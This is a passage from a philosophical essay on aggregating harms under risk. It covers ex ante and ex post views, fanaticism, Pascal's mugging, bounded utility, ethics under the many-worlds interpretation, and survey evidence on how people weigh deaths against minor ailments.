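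Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use the principle to argue against ex ante Pareto, on which Harsanyi's theorem depends. It also casts doubt on Norcross's premise about five million small risks. If exactly five people are going to die, someone who rejects trading lives for headaches would protect them if they knew who the five were, whoever they turned out to be, and so should protect them now. But the principle rules out the vaccine for the same reason, if the disease is too mild to count against a death. It also doesn't settle whether to save the Texans or the New Yorkers, because an agent with full information would save the Texans in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and the New Yorkers in the other.

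Francis tries to keep the ex ante approach but removes its bias against statistical victims. He points out that limited aggregation uses the "strength" of a claim for three purposes, and that the same number need not serve all of them:

- How much a claim adds to the total depends on the person's expected loss.
- Whether a claim can make other claims irrelevant also depends on the expected loss.
- Whether a claim stays relevant against stronger ones depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, however unlikely.

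Each New Yorker might die, so their claims can be weighed against the Texans' certain deaths, and 800 expected deaths outweigh 100. For the same reason, the 800 people in the lottery outweigh Ted. The vaccine is permissible because no child has an overall claim against it. When Ted faces a 99% risk of death, his large expected loss makes the broken fingers irrelevant. In all four cases in the table, the proposal gives the answer that most opponents of full aggregation would want.

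Judging harms by each person's expected loss gives a much less welcome answer when one random Californian will die unless everyone in Texas gets a migraine. Each Californian's expected loss is too small to make the migraines irrelevant, so this approach implies that the agent should let the Californian die if there are enough Texans. Horton considers it bizarre to save an identified person no matter how many others would suffer trivial harms, but not to do the same for a statistical person.

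Francis replies that people already accept such trades. In-flight entertainment systems account for perhaps 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If they cause the same share of the 3.3 million deaths from air pollution in 2015, they kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines should remove the screens. Removing them would seem more plausible if making the screens leaked a chemical certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy. Like Norcross's example of speed limits, this shows what people tolerate, but they may never have thought about the deaths.

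Under Francis's proposal, an agent who chooses to spare the Texans would reverse that choice after learning the Californian's name, whatever the name was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle rules out such reversals.

The proposal also depends on how the agent identifies people. In another of Francis's cases, Superman will die of a virus, and he is equally likely to be Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. The agent can describe this as two men each facing a 50% risk of death or as one man facing certain death, and the two descriptions can lead to different choices. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that ex ante Pareto is not completely defined either. Francis's solution is to follow each person's own view of their risks, but he offers it only for cases where everyone has the same information.

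### People in the far future

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies these approaches to longtermism, the view that people should focus on improving the prospects of those who will live in the very far future. One conservative estimate puts the expected number of these future people at 100 trillion. A project that reduced each one's risk of early death by one in a trillion would save 100 lives in expectation, although none of them would notice the difference in their prospects.

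In Curran's main example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. Ex ante, however, it reduces each person's risk by only one in two million, which is too little to count against a patient's certain death.

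The ex post approach also favours the patients, because the research will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. It would give a different answer if the 100 million people faced independent risks. An online *Summary* of Curran's earlier working paper explains that the research would then save about fifty people, and that an ex post version of limited aggregation would require the philanthropist to fund it. The ex post approach therefore counts fifty expected deaths when about fifty people are likely to die, but not when there is a tiny chance that all 100 million will.

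Curran concludes that people who are sceptical about aggregation should also be sceptical about most long-term projects, and may not even be permitted to choose them. Readers could also take the example as a reason to doubt scepticism about aggregation. The *Summary* reports her suggestion that there may be no theory that both allows work on catastrophic risks and supports stopping a train to save an unconscious man when this would make a vast number of passengers late.

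Francis's proposal seems to do both. The man's certain death makes the delays irrelevant. The 100 million people's claims stay relevant because each of them might die, and 50 expected deaths outweigh ten. But the proposal sets no minimum probability for a risk of death to count. If more than ten trillion people each faced a one in a trillion chance of dying in the same catastrophe, preventing it would take priority over saving the ten patients, even though the catastrophe would almost certainly never happen.

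## Can a tiny chance of vast suffering justify a certain atrocity?

Like Francis's proposal, an optimiser that minimises expected suffering can prioritise preventing an extremely unlikely catastrophe over sparing people a harm that is certain. There is no limit to the trades it will accept, because a large enough catastrophe can outweigh the certain harm however small its probability.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a vast outcome can outweigh a certain one. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it for gains as the view that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, there is some finite gain so large that that chance of it is better than the sure gain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives the version for losses. For any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite loss y such that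 losing x for certain is better than a p chance of losing y. On this view, if x is an atrocity, a p chance of enough suffering elsewhere is worse, however terrible the atrocity and however small p is.

### A thousand people

Suppose an optimiser can torture 1,000 people, and that doing so would remove a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that 10³⁰ other people suffer the same torture. With each person's torture as one unit, the scores are:

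E(torture the thousand) = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

E(refrain) = 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10,000,000,000

Refraining scores ten million times worse, so the optimiser tortures the thousand, although this will almost certainly turn out to have prevented nothing.

It would refrain only if the probability of the larger harm were below 10⁻²⁷. Nobody can tell from observation whether a probability is above or below that threshold. Someone who ran a billion trials a second would wait, on average, about 3,000 years for an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, for one with a probability of 10⁻²⁷.

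Doubting the estimate does little to protect the thousand people. If the optimiser gives the figure of 10⁻²⁰ only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the larger harm impossible, the overall probability is 10⁻²². That is still 100,000 times the level below which it would refrain from the torture. To refrain, it would have to be more than 99.99999% sure that the figure was wrong. It would also refrain if it thought the torture had a 2 in 10²⁰ chance of causing the larger harm by some other route, but its decision would then depend on which of two guessed probabilities was larger.

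### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson's main example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run human minds living blissful lives forever. The donation has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of bringing infinitely many such lives into existence.

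The research has a higher expected value than the bednets, and would even if the bednets saved a billion people. This also holds if the number of blissful lives is finite but large enough. A suffering metric gives those lives no value, but an optimiser using one would fund any research with the same tiny chance of preventing enough torture.

Wilkinson's own intuition is against the research, but he distrusts that intuition, partly because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also thinks that every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse implications.

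### Fifty thousand trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

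The same series works for harm, starting with the certain torture of a thousand people. Each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%, which seems worse than the step before. If "worse than" is transitive, a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ that 10^50,003 people will be tortured is worse than the certain torture of a thousand.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unwelcome features: it is fanatical (they say "reckless"), it gives up transitivity, or it is "timid". A timid theory of harm holds that a slight drop in probability can sometimes offset any increase in the number of victims, however small a drop must be to count as slight. They think timidity is even less plausible about suffering than about happiness, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

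Broome's objection to spectrum arguments is weaker here, because a finite number of repeated 0.1% cuts can bring a probability as close to zero as one likes, and no natural line separates high probabilities from low ones. The argument can still fail if the largest acceptable cut shrinks as the number of victims grows. Wilkinson concedes that rejecting one of the argument's steps may seem more plausible than accepting fanaticism, and he relies more on his other arguments.

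### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

One of those arguments concerns events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas have a version about creating happy lives, which also works for harm. Suppose there is a probability p that n people in a distant galaxy will suffer torture, whatever the agent does. The agent must choose between two risks to people nearby:

- Small risk: n people suffer torture with a tiny probability q, in circumstances where the distant people escape.
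- Large risk: N people suffer torture with probability p, in the same circumstances as the distant people.

If N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q, the large risk is obviously worse. But across both galaxies, the small risk gives a p + q chance of n victims, and the large risk gives a p chance of n + N victims. A timid theory implies that, for some such numbers, the slightly lower probability makes up for the extra victims, so the large risk is no worse.

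Parfit complained that the average rule makes Egyptology relevant to whether to have children. Wilkinson raises a similar objection against opponents of fanaticism. They could reply that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes the ranking, so what happened in ancient Egypt doesn't matter. But Wilkinson shows that their degree of uncertainty about the past can still matter.

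His argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. A sure gain of v lifts the world's total past a given level only if the total was already within v of it. A long shot that succeeds with probability ε can lift the total past that level from much further below. If the agent's uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely than the sure gain to reach each level, so it is better.

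Now suppose the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilisation, and years of research could remove it. Whatever the researchers found, an opponent of fanaticism would then judge the long shot no better than the sure gain. But until the researchers finish, the opponent has to judge the long shot better. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational and calls his argument the Indology objection.

The objection doesn't apply to a metric that counts only suffering. It needs a total that could be indefinitely high or low, as happiness minus suffering might be, but total suffering can't fall below zero. Committing the atrocity rules out the lowest total that would be possible if the agent refrained, so stochastic dominance can't favour the atrocity.

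Russell rejects the galaxy argument for a different reason. The argument applies separability to risky options, and he shows that this conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and heads on toss n creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so each is worse than W. Separability then implies that X here and Y in a distant galaxy are together worse than two copies of W.

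But an extra coin toss can link X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery keeps its original probabilities, yet X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The pair can't be both worse than those two copies and equally good. Russell also argues that the general principle behind the Indology objection is inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricted versions of both principles still support fanaticism, though, and he doesn't know whether it is true.

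### A ceiling on how bad things can get

Bounded aggregation put a ceiling on each kind of pain. Bounded utility puts one on the badness of a whole outcome. Suppose the torture of n people counts as:

B(n) = 10¹² × n ÷ (n + 10¹²)

Suppose a measure of suffering counts a thousand victims as almost exactly 1,000, but counts no number of victims as more than a trillion. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of any harm then counts as at most a hundred-millionth of one person's torture, so an optimiser using this measure would not torture a thousand people to prevent it. It would still torture them to remove a 1 in 100 million chance of harm to 10³⁰ people, because that chance counts as about 10,000 victims.

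The ceiling also makes the optimiser careless about very large harms. Suppose a coin toss decides between two results under each option:

| Option | Victims if heads | Victims if tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10³⁰ | 1 |
| Second | 10⁸⁰ | 0 |

The optimiser takes the second option, because 10³⁰ victims already count as nearly a trillion and any beyond that add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar case, in which a bounded theory gives up an immense number of happy years to avoid one extra second of misery.

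Wilkinson objects that bounded utility makes rankings depend on scale. With this formula, the optimiser chooses 10 certain victims over an even chance of 30, but if both numbers of victims are multiplied by a trillion, it chooses the even chance. Wilkinson thinks the ranking should not change with scale if each victim matters equally.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of choices, but that people live only once and too briefly for extremely unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this argument applies better to choices about one's own life than to moral choices, because countless agents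 make moral choices and their gambles, taken together, may turn out well.

A more basic problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that any outcome can be divided into more specific, less likely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of a vast number of slightly different decades, so an agent who ignored every tiny chance would ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. But when a harm's probability is close to the cutoff, a minute difference in that probability matters more than any difference in the harm's size.

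Small risks also accumulate. Suppose an optimiser ignores probabilities below one in a million and makes a million independent choices, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe. It ignores every one of these risks, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a more permissive theory, in which agents must obey stochastic dominance but may otherwise weigh risks as they choose. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that people are uncertain enough about how much value the universe contains for dominance to favour many long shots with probabilities of one in a billion, and probably much lower ones. In more extreme cases, agents may be free to refuse. The theory avoids an arbitrary threshold, but an optimiser can't use it to choose when neither option dominates. Under a metric that counts only suffering, dominance can't settle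 the less extreme cases either, because it can never require a sure harm to prevent an uncertain one.

### Living with fanaticism

A fanatical theory that admits infinite harms must rank any chance of infinite suffering as worse than the certainty of any finite amount. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. Fanatical descendants would probably still spend nearly everything on looking for it and very little on building a finite utopia. In practice the two aims may overlap, since a flourishing civilisation is most likely to find infinite value if it exists. Even so, a fanatic's main reason to avoid smoking might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite happiness.

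An agent who is unsure whether fanaticism is correct may still end up with fanatical preferences. Some philosophers think agents should treat uncertainty between moral theories like any other uncertainty, and maximise expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people, and find that such an agent's preferences must be fanatical if it gives any credence to a fanatical theory. They suggest this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for example by following the theory one finds most likely.

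### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God worthwhile. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if not paid, to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than the one in Yudkowsky's dust-speck case. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an optimiser that minimises expected deaths will pay unless the probability that the threat is real is unimaginably small.

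The small probability alone does not make this absurd. Russell describes Kayla, who has a cough that is very likely an allergy but misses her mother's birthday to avoid possibly giving her grandfather COVID-19. Her sacrifice is sensible even though it probably protects no one. Kayla can base her estimate of the risk on what people know about coughs and infections. But almost the only evidence for the stranger's threat is the stranger's word, and the stranger can easily raise the number of threatened victims if the optimiser hesitates.

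Perhaps the threat becomes less credible as the number grows. If its probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, the expected harm stays small. Yudkowsky doubted that it falls so fast, because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe, and a probability as low as 1/3^^^^3 is hard to justify.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" answer that keeps classical decision theory. For every being who would punish a refusal to pay, another might punish payment, so the possibilities cancel out. This resembles the objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. But with stakes this large, the possibilities have to cancel almost perfectly. If the stranger's threat is even slight evidence in one direction, the remaining difference in expected suffering can still determine the choice.

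These replies wouldn't save the thousand people if the odds were known. Suppose a machine will torture 10³⁰ people if 66 fair coins all land heads, and torturing the thousand would switch it off. The chance of 66 heads is about 1.4 in 10²⁰. Nobody is lying to the optimiser and the probability isn't in doubt, yet it still tortures the thousand. Ignoring small probabilities would spare them, and it also protects against muggers, as an online *Summary* of a paper by Petra Kosonen notes.

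### When one kind of suffering outranks the rest

Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism holds that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. It doesn't protect the thousand either, since both options involve torture. Views that give one kind of harm priority over any amount of another also have a problem with risk, which arises even when the numbers aren't astronomical.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith uses double scores like those of lexical total utilitarianism, with deaths first and headaches second. The drive to the pharmacy, with its 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, has expected scores of (−0.0000001, 0), while leaving n people with headaches scores (0, −n). The drive is worse however large n is. If every option carries some risk of death, any difference in that risk settles the choice, regardless of the headaches.

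Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that views that give graver harms absolute priority over lesser ones have three ways to handle risk. If any risk of the graver harm takes priority, almost everything is forbidden. If the harm takes priority only when it is certain, the priority is useless, because almost nothing is certain. The third way is to give the harm priority only when its probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and two separate acts each cure a great many headaches but carry a 0.9% chance of causing torture. Each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so doing both is forbidden.

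Suppose that not punishing the innocent had this priority. Applying the threshold to whole series of acts would then forbid almost any criminal justice system, because over millions of trials an innocent person will almost certainly go to prison. Applying it to the risk each person faces gives a worse result. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, he has to let the computer destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

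Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that lexical views can give satisfactory guidance. Smith builds on Lee-Stronach's proposal to ignore sufficiently small risks, but shows that it easily fails. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 5 million, and ten pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a 1 in 10 million chance, which is below the threshold.

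Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, those that would need a special explanation, instead of improbable ones. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need such an explanation, such as failed brakes, so the agent may ignore it. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, however finely one divides the outcomes. The rule therefore permits the drive and forbids handing over a pill. But the same is true however large the pile is, so one poisoned pill among 10³⁰ would still rule out using the pills to relieve any number of headaches.

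Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. Every harm then counts in proportion to its probability, as in expected suffering, and small risks cause no special difficulty. But enough headaches can then outweigh a torture, and unless the total has a limit, a small enough chance of a large enough harm can outweigh the torture of a thousand people.

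## Does it matter morally if every possible outcome is real?

When 66 coin tosses control the torture machine, torturing the thousand people almost certainly prevents nothing. If 66 quantum measurements replace the coins, then on one interpretation of quantum mechanics every sequence of results happens, including the one that sets off the machine. In that case, 10³⁰ people really do suffer if the optimiser spares the thousand.

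Quantum mechanics often describes a particle as being in several states at once, such as spin-up and spin-down. In the textbook theory, a measurement selects one of them at random. The theory assigns each result a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule gives the result's probability as the squared size of that number. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the random selection. On his many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own quantum branch with its own copy of the experimenter. Each branch still has a weight, the squared size of its amplitude, but the weight is no longer the chance that the branch will exist. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, thinks the interpretation fails, but notes that physicists have never agreed either that it works or that anyone has refuted it.

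If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, someone suffers the harms we would otherwise call merely possible. A measure of expected suffering multiplies the harm in each outcome by the probability that it occurs. But every quantum branch is certain to exist, so anyone using the measure to minimise suffering has to weight the harms by something other than that probability.

### Weights in place of probabilities

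In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent would use the weights exactly as other people use probabilities. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned this into a mathematical proof. The central argument has two steps, told here with a headache in place of Wallace's reward:

1. A measurement has two results of equal weight, and one of them brings a headache. It makes no difference which one. If the agent's successors erase the record of the result, the physical state is the same either way, with half the weight on a headache and half on none.
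2. Now suppose spin-up has a weight of 2/3 and brings a headache, while spin-down has a weight of 1/3 and doesn't. A second measurement, with no effect on anyone's head, can split the spin-up branch into two of 1/3 each. That leaves three equal branches, two of them with headaches. If the extra split doesn't matter, the original headache must count for 2/3, which is its weight.

Wallace also assumes that the agent's preferences form a complete and transitive ranking and don't conflict with those of its successors. Together with a few more technical axioms, these assumptions imply that the agent must rank options by a weighted sum. An optimiser that does so makes the same choices as one that believes in a single world with ordinary probabilities.

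Someone who cares equally about every quantum branch would object to the second step, because the extra split raises the share of branches containing a headache from one in two to two in three. Wallace replies that nobody could act on this concern, because quantum branches have no definite number. Branching is constant, and the count depends on how finely one distinguishes branches. The total weight of the branches with headaches barely depends on that choice.

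Kent doubts that weighting is rational just because it is the only workable method. He imagines simulators who copy a world an unknown number of times and write a number into each copy, so that the numbers for each outcome add up to a known total. The inhabitants would like to count every copy equally but can't. They could consistently use the numbers as weights, although the numbers mean nothing. He also points out that quantum weights are slightly vague, so an agent can't rank every pair of options as Wallace requires. This objection is weaker, since a vague weight near 0.7 is still clearly larger than one near 0.2.

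Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, also denies that the proof shows it would be rational to follow the Born rule. He says the argument may be circular, because the physics Wallace uses to define the branches may already rely on the rule.

Counting every observer equally, however, is hard to reconcile with the evidence for quantum mechanics. Suppose physicists repeat a measurement many times, with a weight of 0.9 on spin-up each time. If every resulting observer counts equally, almost all of them see spin-up about half the time, not nine times in ten. People who count this way must therefore regard the experimental results that support quantum mechanics as extremely unrepresentative. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) uses equal counting to make this point, but adds that nothing in the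 many-worlds interpretation favors the usual weights either.

### The caring measure

The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends weighting but doesn't claim that anyone has proved it. In Greaves (2003), *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Alice, an experimenter, knows that she will have two successors, one for each result of a measurement, so she has no reason to feel uncertain. She still needs a "caring measure", a measure of how much to care about each successor, and Greaves thinks it should match the weights.

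In another of her examples, someone who hates olives can sign a form before a spin measurement. If they sign, the successor who sees spin-up has to eat olives and the one who sees spin-down gets chocolate. Otherwise, neither eats anything. If chocolate is better than nothing by as much as olives are worse, the person should sign when the chocolate branch has more than half the weight.

Greaves thinks Deutsch and Wallace assume too much when they treat the way a measurement splits the world as irrelevant. She rejects caring equally about every branch because the number of branches is undefined, and she accepts caring about branches in proportion to their weight as close to a basic principle. She argues that people have no deeper justification for caring about their own futures either, and that nobody has found a plausible systematic alternative to caring by weight.

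### Price's objection

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, argues that fairness gives a reason to think it matters morally whether every possible outcome is real. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, and he accepts the small risks of the operation. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price is much less happy with this plan, and hearing that the other ward is in a quantum branch of very low weight doesn't comfort him.

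If there is only one world, a decision-maker can largely ignore an improbable victim because that person almost certainly won't exist, but in many worlds the victim does exist. Price therefore compares the choice to one that affects a group of children, where a parent may refuse to let one child suffer for small benefits to the others. A weighted sum always allows such trades if the total benefits are large enough. He suggests that people might instead refuse to knowingly let any successor fall below a set minimum.

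Fairness can conflict with axioms like Wallace's, so it doesn't help much to reply that they seem reasonable. Price gives the example of choosing between a will that leaves $1,000 to each of seven children and one that leaves $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it worse because it is unjust.

Greaves answered that dividing goods among different people is a different problem, because all of Alice's successors are Alice. Price thinks this is irrelevant, since people make decisions according to what they care about now, whether or not they will be the ones affected. Greaves's answer also covers only one person's successors. If a drive to the pharmacy cures the driver's headache in most quantum branches and kills a pedestrian in a few, the benefits and the harm go to different people. (Fairness can also favour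 a quantum lottery. Diamond wanted to toss a coin for a single painkiller to give both patients a chance, and a quantum toss would give some successors of each patient the painkiller itself.)

Kent turns Price's concern into a rule, which he calls Price-Rawlsian after Price and John Rawls. It ranks options first by how badly off the worst-off successor is, and then by the total weight of the branches where someone is that badly off. Applied to everyone's successors, the rule favours sparing the thousand people. Someone is tortured in some quantum branch whatever the optimiser does, but if the optimiser refrains, those branches have a total weight of only about 1.4 in 10²⁰.

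The rule has unattractive results elsewhere. Following it would mean accepting the torture of 10³⁰ people in branches with a weight of 0.50 to avoid the torture of one person in branches with a weight of 0.51. Like other views that give grave harms absolute priority, it also forbids the drive to the pharmacy if a fatal crash is the worst thing at stake.

Weighting branches does not solve the problem of fanaticism. Kent notes that a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the weighted sum by 100,000. The sum may also not be finite. If branches have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the suffering in them is 3, 9, 27 and so on, their contributions are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, which grow without limit.

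### The spa and the dentist

The choice between counting and weighting also affects when suffering should happen. In *Ethics in Many Worlds*, Moorhouse uses a simplified model in which every world splits into ten each day. He can book five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time, at the same price and with no lasting effects. By then there will be 10¹⁰ copies of him, so if each copy counts fully, the later booking produces 20 billion hours of pleasure.

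If the copies share the original weight equally, each has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, and the later booking is worth 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 2 = 2 hours. In Moorhouse's reverse case, a dentist can perform an unpleasant one-hour procedure today or, with new equipment, a half-hour version in ten days.

| Option | Hours, counting worlds | Hours, weighting worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Spa today | 5 | 5 |
| Spa in ten days | 20 billion | 2 |
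| Dentist today | 1 | 1 |
| Dentist in ten days | 5 billion | 0.5 |

Counting favours the later spa visit even if it lasts only two microseconds, and the earlier dental appointment even if it lasts all day. Weighting favours the ordinary choices of going to the spa today and waiting for the better dentist.

With the earlier figures of 1 unit for a mild headache and 1,000 for an hour of agony, an optimiser that counted worlds would score one headache ten days from now at 10 billion units. It would put almost ten million people through an hour of agony today to prevent that headache. It would also have an urgent reason to end all life, since each day's delay would multiply the suffering by ten.

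Moorhouse points out that even a small chance that counting is right could dominate a decision. Someone who gave counting a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and otherwise expected the usual results, would value the later spa visit at about 22 hours and still choose it. The average rule avoids this, because copying everyone leaves the average unchanged, but Moorhouse doesn't think that makes up for the rule's other problems.

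Price also asks why a quantum branch's weight should affect how much an experience in it matters. The physicist Lev Vaidman observed that he can't feel how much weight his own branch has, and a toothache presumably hurts just as much in a branch of low weight. One commenter replied that weight extends the idea of counting, as when a utilitarian multiplies a pain by the number of people who have it, and isn't a property of the pain itself. This explains how weighting can be coherent even though the toothache feels the same, but Price can still ask why a real victim in a low-weight branch should count as only a tiny fraction of a victim.

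### What changes in practice

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that people who accept many worlds should drive "ultracautiously", because every motorist injures people in some quantum branches. Vinding disagrees in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, arguing that someone who wants to reduce suffering should aim for the least suffering across all branches, not the fewest branches in which they personally injure anyone. Extreme caution might increase suffering by preventing people from helping others. Vinding also argues that one should minimise expected suffering whether there is one world or many, and that an infinite universe would contain every unlikely accident even without many worlds.

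This is convincing to someone who already accepts a weighted sum. It is less convincing to someone who judges risks ex post and would therefore prevent many broken fingers rather than stop the lottery in which Bill is the only player. If a quantum measurement decides the draw, one of Bill's successors certainly dies. An ex post view that gives that death full weight would have to treat Bill's lottery like the one with 99 million players, which would make almost every small risk hard to justify.

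Vinding also doubts that the amount of suffering grows as worlds branch. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues that the number of distinguishable universes doesn't increase exponentially. On this view, the worlds are like strands of a rope that were there all along and then separate. Moorhouse is not sure that minds work this way. If someone split every wire of a conscious computer to make two conscious computers, it would be odd to say that the original had contained two minds from the start. Vinding leaves the wider question open, and warns that his wish to preserve common sense may have biased him.

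### Every history

Knutzen argues in *Every History* that an infinite universe would probably contain every physically possible history of finite length, and that nothing anyone does affects which histories occur. Suppose you can easily help a woman called Ayumi. Elsewhere, people almost exactly like you face the same choice, and perhaps two-thirds of them help. The laws of physics determine that proportion, so your choice doesn't alter it. Helping Ayumi makes things better locally but doesn't change the moral quality of the universe as a whole.

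A metric that adds up suffering everywhere would give an infinite total whatever the optimiser did. Some philosophers have proposed ways around this, such as comparing only the parts of the universe that an agent can affect. Knutzen grants that one of these may work, but thinks it would still be unclear, from a point of view that favours no location, why it should matter whether Ayumi gets help in this history. One answer is that this particular Ayumi will be better off and nobody will be worse off. That answer depends on picking her out from her duplicates, and Knutzen argues that ethics needs this kind of local perspective.

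Knutzen lists the many-worlds interpretation as one way in which every history could be real, but his argument may not fully apply to it. Greaves rejects the assumption that a person making a decision chooses each option in some quantum branch. On her account, an agent chooses between whole sets of branches, and only the chosen set comes about. Helping could then increase the weight of the branches in which Ayumi gets help. Price is less confident because any intention has some small chance of failing, so an agent who decides to help will have some successors who help and others who don't. This makes it harder to say what the decision achieved.

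Knutzen's own solution is to limit the duty to promote value to "around here", which could include everything we can physically affect. He adds that people are owed respect wherever they are, so torture remains wrong however often it happens elsewhere. A suffering metric has no term for respect, but it can include the geographical limit. The limit restores an optimiser's reason to help Ayumi, but it also gives R. N. Smart's ruler a reason to use the weapon, which would otherwise make no difference to the suffering in the universe as a whole.

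## What do people judge in these cases, and can the judgements be trusted?

Philosophers often reject a measure because "most people" would find its recommendations abhorrent. Surveys support some of these claims, but respondents disagree with each other a great deal, and small changes to a question can change their answers.

### A life against any number of minor ailments

In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) surveyed 389 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Respondents advised a health system that could fund only one of two cures. They first chose between curing 100 people of a fatal disease and curing 100 people of a lesser condition. Those who chose the fatal disease then said how many cures of the lesser condition would be as worth funding as the 100 cures of the fatal disease, or that no number would be enough. Respondents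 did this exercise once for a nail disease that causes minor discomfort and once for paraplegia.

For the nail disease, 71% said that no number of cures would be enough, against 13% for paraplegia. Each person's two answers together show which view they fit:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Enough paraplegia outweighs the deaths, but no amount of nail disease does (limited aggregation) | 33% |
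| Enough of either condition outweighs the deaths (full aggregation) | 12% |
| No amount of either condition outweighs the deaths | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

Limited aggregation was almost three times as popular as full aggregation, but only a third of the respondents fitted it.

People fell into the last group mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal disease and 100 of paraplegia, although they had rated the disease as worse. Some may have refused to choose. Others may agree with the philosopher John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that a rescuer is allowed to take the point of view of anyone affected. It is permissible for someone facing paraplegia to put their own cure before a stranger's life, so on Taurek's view the rescuer is also allowed to put that person's cure first.

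Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, found even stronger resistance to adding up minor harms. They asked 77 Americans how many people with a harmless cyst on the hand there would have to be before a hospital should treat them instead of ten patients with fatal appendicitis. Of these, 94% said no number would be enough. But 39% gave that answer in all six comparisons, including one between constant headaches and a bad knee, so some of them may have been rejecting trade-offs in general. The sample was also small.

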